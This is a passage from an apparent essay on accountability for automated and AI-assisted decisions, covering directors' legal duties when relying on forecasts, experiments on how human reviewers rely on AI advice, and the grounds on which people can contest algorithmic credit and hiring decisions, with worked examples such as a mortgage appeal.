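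The authority penalised the way Uber made these decisions and didn't need to show that any particular driver was innocent. Using even a very accurate fraud detector in this way would have broken the rule. Suppose software flags a driver for taking a route 40% longer than usual, but the driver was avoiding a closed bridge. A person who asked him would learn this in a minute, but the software's past accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Ratings have a different weakness, since they are customers' judgements and can contain their prejudices.

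Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### What directors must know before they decide

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts rarely second-guess a business decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and informed themselves adequately first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent. They had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without seeing any documents that supported the price. The court ruled against them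 even though the price was well above the market value of the shares.

Directors don't have to redo their experts' work. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A model is none of these, so directors are safer relying on a named person who has tested the model and can answer for its forecast. They must still think for themselves. In the 2011 Centro case, an Australian court held that directors had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The company's accountants had also missed the error, but the directors knew enough about the debts to notice it.

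A company can use an unexplained forecast as part of an informed decision, but when the decision is large and hard to reverse, it needs reasons beyond the model's recommendation.

Suppose a board paper recommends closing a pump factory. The factory earns €200 on each pump before fixed costs of €16 million a year. A model forecasts sales of 70,000 pumps a year, so the factory would lose €2 million a year, or €10 million over five years. Closing it would cost €6 million, so on these invented figures closure would save €4 million. A director should be able to answer these questions before voting.

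| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| What data did the model use? | Ten years of orders up to December; the plant's largest customer signed a new contract in March |
| How wrong were its past forecasts? | Three of eight similar products sold at least 6% more than forecast |
| What does it assume? | A rival will keep selling a similar pump for a third less |
| What would change the result? | Sales of 74,000 pumps a year |

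At 74,000 pumps, the plant would lose €1.2 million a year, or €6 million over five years, the same as the cost of closing it. The recommendation therefore depends on a difference of less than 6%, and the model has underestimated sales by at least that much in three cases out of eight. The board should ask for a new forecast that includes the March contract. It could also wait a year, which would cost about €2 million if the forecast is right but would provide real sales figures, which the company can't get once the plant closes.

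Directors can answer these questions without knowing how the model works inside, but knowing what drove the forecast would also help. If the analysts rerun it without last year's fall in orders and get 85,000 pumps, the fall explains most of the result. A director may know that the largest customer had paused its orders while it moved warehouses. Workers' representatives can't do much with a forecast that nobody can explain either, and EU law requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult them and give them the reasons in writing.

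### The business case against broad duties to explain

Companies object that explanations cost too much. An employer that rejects 10,000 applicants a year and spends 15 minutes of a €40-an-hour recruiter's time on each explanation would pay €100,000. If it explained only on request and one applicant in twenty asked, it would pay €5,000. The objection is right about coat sales forecasts and other decisions that can hurt only the company, where a duty to explain would waste money. But if explanations are expensive because nobody can find out why the tool rejected people, the employer can't justify the rejections and should change the tool.

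Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls the secrecy around proprietary algorithms one of the central obstacles to accountability, and proposes protecting employees who reveal wrongdoing. But most explanations don't reveal trade secrets. A rejected applicant needs to know, for example, that the employer wanted three years of payroll experience and found only one in her résumé. She doesn't need the supplier's code. If a dispute depends on the code, a court or regulator can examine it privately, as European credit cases allow.

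Keeping hiring criteria secret hasn't stopped applicants from gaming them. Applicants already stuff their résumés with keywords, and Webster's test shows how well that can work. Criteria that are hard to fake are a better defence. If an employer says it requires a welding certificate, some applicants will earn one, which benefits both them and the employer. Fraud detection is different, because publishing the exact threshold would show dishonest drivers how long a detour they could get away with. But a platform can keep the threshold secret and still tell a driver which trips looked suspicious and ask him to explain them before it suspends his account.

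## Reviewing outputs and handling challenges

Laws and company policies rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes at two points. A reviewer checks the output before anyone acts on it, and someone must later respond to affected people who say it was wrong. Experiments show that reviewers miss many mistakes. People who complain often fail because they can't prove their case with the explanation they receive.

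### Experiments with reviewers

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick out applicants with strong maths for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter worked either alone or with an AI aid, and those with the aid knew roughly how accurate it was. The results cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and only the last 32 applications each assessed, after a practice round.

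| Aid | Time per application | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | About 30 seconds | 53% | About 75.5% |
| 85% accurate | About 19 seconds | 74% | About 74.5% |
| Always right | About 19 seconds | 85% | About 85% |

This experiment doesn't prove that a better aid makes reviewers worse, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters with the 85% aid scored about one percentage point lower than those with the 75% aid, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. The difference was clearer, but still borderline, on a second measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Dell'Acqua's figures contradict Ethan Mollick's claim in Big Think that recruiters with the better aid did worse even than those with none. There is firmer evidence that recruiters put in more effort with the weaker aid, spending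 about ten seconds longer on each application.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% aid on its own would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is good advice where a track record can justify the decision, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who needs a reason. The recruiters also had little information that the aid lacked. Collins notes that the instructions described the better aid more favorably, so the wording may have made the recruiters less careful.

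In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After judging each review, participants saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI gave no explanations, people got 55.5% right at first and 53.9% right after seeing its advice. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the advice was right only 50% of the time. Buijsman presents the result as a failure to benefit from a system that was 86% accurate, but that figure comes from the model's own test, not from the reviews people judged.

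The experiment is more informative about when people change their minds. People switched 29.6% of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right, and kept their answer 71.9% of the time when they were right and the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised the rate of correct switching to 38.9% and left the rate of keeping correct answers about the same, at 69.5%. Suppose people switched at these rates with advice that was right 86% of the time, on easy and hard reviews alike. By the author's estimate, they would be right about 65% of the time without explanations and 67% with them, which is better than working alone but far worse than the advice itself.

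Newer studies also find that explanations mostly help people accept good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language improved people's use of advice by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points overall. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not help them spot mistakes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led people to accept more correct advice but also to abandon more of their own correct answers. When a language model is wrong, people can do worse with it than without it. Mollick describes a business problem, chosen for its misleading data, that consultants solved 84% of the time alone and only 60% to 70% of the time with AI.

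### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different answer from the AI's. If a benefit file takes 12 minutes to check properly, she can check 35 in a seven-hour day. If her manager sends her 140, she has three minutes for each and will have to accept most outputs without a proper check. Rewards and penalties don't reliably make up for the lack of time. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested bonuses, deductions and time limits on the hotel-review task, and the pressure sometimes improved and sometimes worsened people's use of the AI's advice.

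The reviewer also needs evidence that didn't come from the AI. She can't discover that a system misread a payslip, for example, without looking at the payslip. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence were less inclined to rely on the system, while those who used its explanations were more inclined to. Sceptical people may have preferred the evidence, though, so this doesn't prove that evidence makes people careful.

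AI can help to collect such evidence without recommending anything. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. This doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better people, but the recruiters could judge each applicant's answers for themselves.

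The reviewer should record her own view before she sees the output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. But people also cling to their first answers, as they did with the hotel reviews, so when her view and the output differ, a second reviewer should decide between them without knowing which is the AI's. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has no time for this and should go straight to the patient.

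None of these experiments tested whether reviewers need authority to disagree, but the other conditions achieve little without it. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer will accept it. Employers should require the same amount of writing for either decision and shouldn't set a target for agreement.

Reviewers should also know how often the system is wrong. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who used a weak AI adviser to detect lies did worse than they could have done alone, but their performance recovered once they learned how weak it was. An accuracy percentage by itself may have less effect. Buijsman describes a study in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. People adjusted more after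 seeing how the model had performed on their own cases, so an employer should go through real mistakes with its reviewers.

### What an override rate can show

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers override the system, and a rate near zero is a warning sign. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer has accepted its last 400 outputs, she has probably let about 20 mistakes through. But a higher rate doesn't show that she is doing well. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Both could override 100 outputs, even if one corrected every mistake and the other overrode only correct outputs.

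| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0 | 5% | 950 |
| Second | 0 | 50 | 5% | 850 |

Schemmer and colleagues note that a person who accepts correct AI advice may have judged it well or may already have held the same view, and that only an answer recorded before the person sees the advice can distinguish the two. An organisation can test its reviewers more directly by adding 50 files with known errors to their work and counting how many they catch. It must make sure that nobody acts on those files.

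### Why an explanation rarely proves a decision wrong

Some mistakes will get past even a good reviewer, and then the affected person has to show that the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) start by distinguishing recourse, which accepts the decision, from contesting, which disputes it. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and its cut-off sets how much risk it will take. An applicant could find an error at any of four levels, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

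| Where the error lies | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision, given what would really happen | The bank refused her, but she would have repaid |
| The decision, given accurate data of the kind the bank uses | People with her income and debts repay often enough to pass the cut-off |
| A decision about someone similar | The model would wrongly approve a nearly identical applicant |
| An estimate about someone similar | The model puts that applicant's chance of repaying too high, even if its decision is right |

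Only the first two errors are reasons to reverse her refusal, because most models make the other two somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors reach only the two weaker levels, even when the person reading them has sound common sense.

In a version of their own example, each applicant has a rating from 0 to 100 that equals her true percentage chance of repaying. The bank wants to lend to anyone rated 50 or more, but its model is badly wrong.

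| Rating | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26 | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 49 | 98% | Approve | Refuse |
| 55 | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 60 | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 65 | 70% | Approve | Approve |

A loan applicant rated 20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved with a rating of 26. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right, but both ratings should lead to refusal, so the mistake is the approval at 26.

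For the applicant rated 60, LIME would show that a higher rating lowers the model's estimate, which is absurd. The model's estimates for applicants with similar ratings are wrong, yet its decisions are right for everyone rated between 50 and 70. Anchors looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same answer. For the applicant rated 55, it would show that the model approves nearly everyone rated between 25 and 75. The bank should refuse someone rated 49, so the model makes mistakes on applicants with ratings close to hers, but approving her was correct.

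Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar fault using real German credit data. Their model, which was right only 68% of the time, refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 38 more. This was the closest such case they found among all the refused applicants. The model is plainly faulty, but perhaps it should have refused both amounts.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

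Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is **wrong input data**. The invented lender refused its applicant because she scored 30 and needed 40. If €4,000 of her €10,000 debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, her correct score is 42, and the lender can't defend the refusal without denying that its own model works. To find the error, she has to see the data the lender used, and she should be able to try corrected figures in the model.

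A second ground is **relevant evidence that the model left out**. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, and 15% of people with the applicant's income and debts default. The applicant has just signed a permanent employment contract, which the model doesn't consider. If only 6% of similar people with such a contract default, the bank should lend to her. Freiesleben and colleagues give a similar example, in which a student answers an accusation of cheating with drafts and a version history.

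They also show that extra evidence can't make decisions worse on average if the estimates are perfect. Real estimates are imperfect, and the bank may have no data on new contracts, so a person will often have to judge how much the evidence matters. Applicants also tend to send only what helps them, so the bank should ask everyone who submits new evidence the same follow-up questions, such as whether they have taken on other debts.

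### When equally good models disagree

The remaining ground is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models give different answers about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. A bank could train 100 models in the same way and find that they are about equally accurate, but that 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. Either 40 or 60 of the models must be wrong, depending on which decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

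A lender can object, with some justification, that it has to settle on one model and has done so. The 40% is the applicant's chance of approval before the lender draws a model and sees its answer. If refusal is the right decision, a lender that drew one of the 60 models that refuse her has made no mistake, even though the other 40 would have approved her. Reversing every such refusal wouldn't end the problem, because if the lender approved everyone with at least 40 models in their favour, applicants with 39 could make the same complaint.

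Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply if the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the others. But that reason has to concern accuracy, because a lender may sensibly choose the most readable of 100 models without having any evidence that it is right about a particular applicant.

A 60–40 split among the 100 models shows that her refusal depended a good deal on luck. That should get her a fresh decision by a person who asks for more evidence, but it isn't enough by itself to reverse the refusal. If 98 of the models refuse her, the lender can reasonably stand by its decision.

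The lender should draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's case, because otherwise it could choose models that agree. It also needs more than a few models. If the models split evenly about her, two drawn at random will agree half the time, and the lender will then see no sign of the disagreement.

### Evidence that should start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. Counterfactuals are more useful as grounds for a review than the lending examples suggest. An applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more can't prove that she deserved it, but the bank still shouldn't ignore her complaint.

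A counterfactual can be stronger grounds for a challenge when the complaint is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think this alone may be enough to contest the rejection, even if the prediction was accurate.

In other cases, a person needs more facts to challenge an output. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used for low-skilled service jobs. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his illness lowered the result and was barely relevant to the work.

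A counterfactual can also show someone which missing evidence to send. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual shows him that the prediction depends on his diet, so he can send his diagnosis to explain why the usual pattern doesn't fit him.

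The right counterfactual can be hard to find. A firm can pick one that suits it, such as telling Behm he would have got the job with a PhD. Some factors may also matter only in combination. For example, an applicant's chances might change only if he is both white and a man. Testing every combination of three changes takes seven queries, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,023.

Huang and Grote would let affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or extract other people's data. Case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. To find errors in the data, they recommend a much cheaper method: showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

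| Complaint | What the person needs from the firm |
|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The data it used, and a way to test corrections |
| Evidence left out | A list of what the model considers, and a way to submit more |
| Equally good models disagree | The share of comparable models that would decide differently |
| Discrimination | Answers to her own what-if questions |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to the first three. This reading goes further than the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

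### Records when several firms are involved

A challenge can fail because nobody can reconstruct the decision. A bank may take data from a credit agency, a score from a software company and a summary from a language model that another firm runs. Any of these suppliers may change its part the following week. The bank's contracts should therefore specify, before the first decision, who keeps which records. The list below is the author's own.

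| Record | Who usually has it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Each figure used, with its source and date | The credit agency and the bank | Whether a figure was wrong or out of date |
| The scoring model's version, settings and cut-off | The software company | Whether corrected data would change the result |
| The language model's instructions, documents and full answer | The firm that runs it | Whether it misread or omitted something |
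| What the reviewer saw, her first view and her reasons | The bank | Whether a person really made the decision |

One case number should link all these records. The bank needs to keep the language model's original answer, because running the model again may produce a different one and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. The software company should keep each version of its scoring model working for as long as applicants can bring a claim. These records contain personal data, so the bank should restrict access to them and delete them when that period ends.

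### A challenge from complaint to outcome

Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly.

On 2 March the bank writes to Aisha that her monthly debt payments are 45% of her income, above its limit of 40%. The letter lists an income of €4,000 and payments of €1,800. Aisha notices that the payments include €400 for a car loan she finished repaying in January, and on 4 March she sends the bank the car lender's closing statement.

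The statement is enough to start a review, and the bank gives the case to someone who had no part in the refusal. The decision record shows that the credit agency supplied the debt figure on 15 December and that the software company's model was still using it in March. The reviewer confirms with the car lender that the loan has ended, and with Aisha that she has no new debts. Her payments are actually €1,400, or 35% of her income. The reviewer reruns the version of the model that produced the refusal, changing only the debt figure, and it approves the application.

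On 11 March the bank reverses its decision. Interest rates have risen since 2 March, so it offers Aisha the rate she would have got that day. If the car loan had cost only €100 a month, her corrected ratio would have been 42.5% and the refusal would have stood, but the bank should still have corrected the record and told her how far she was from the limit.

The bank then looks for other refusals that relied on agency data more than two months old. It finds 180, asks the agency for current figures, and discovers that six more applicants, none of whom had complained, were within the limit.
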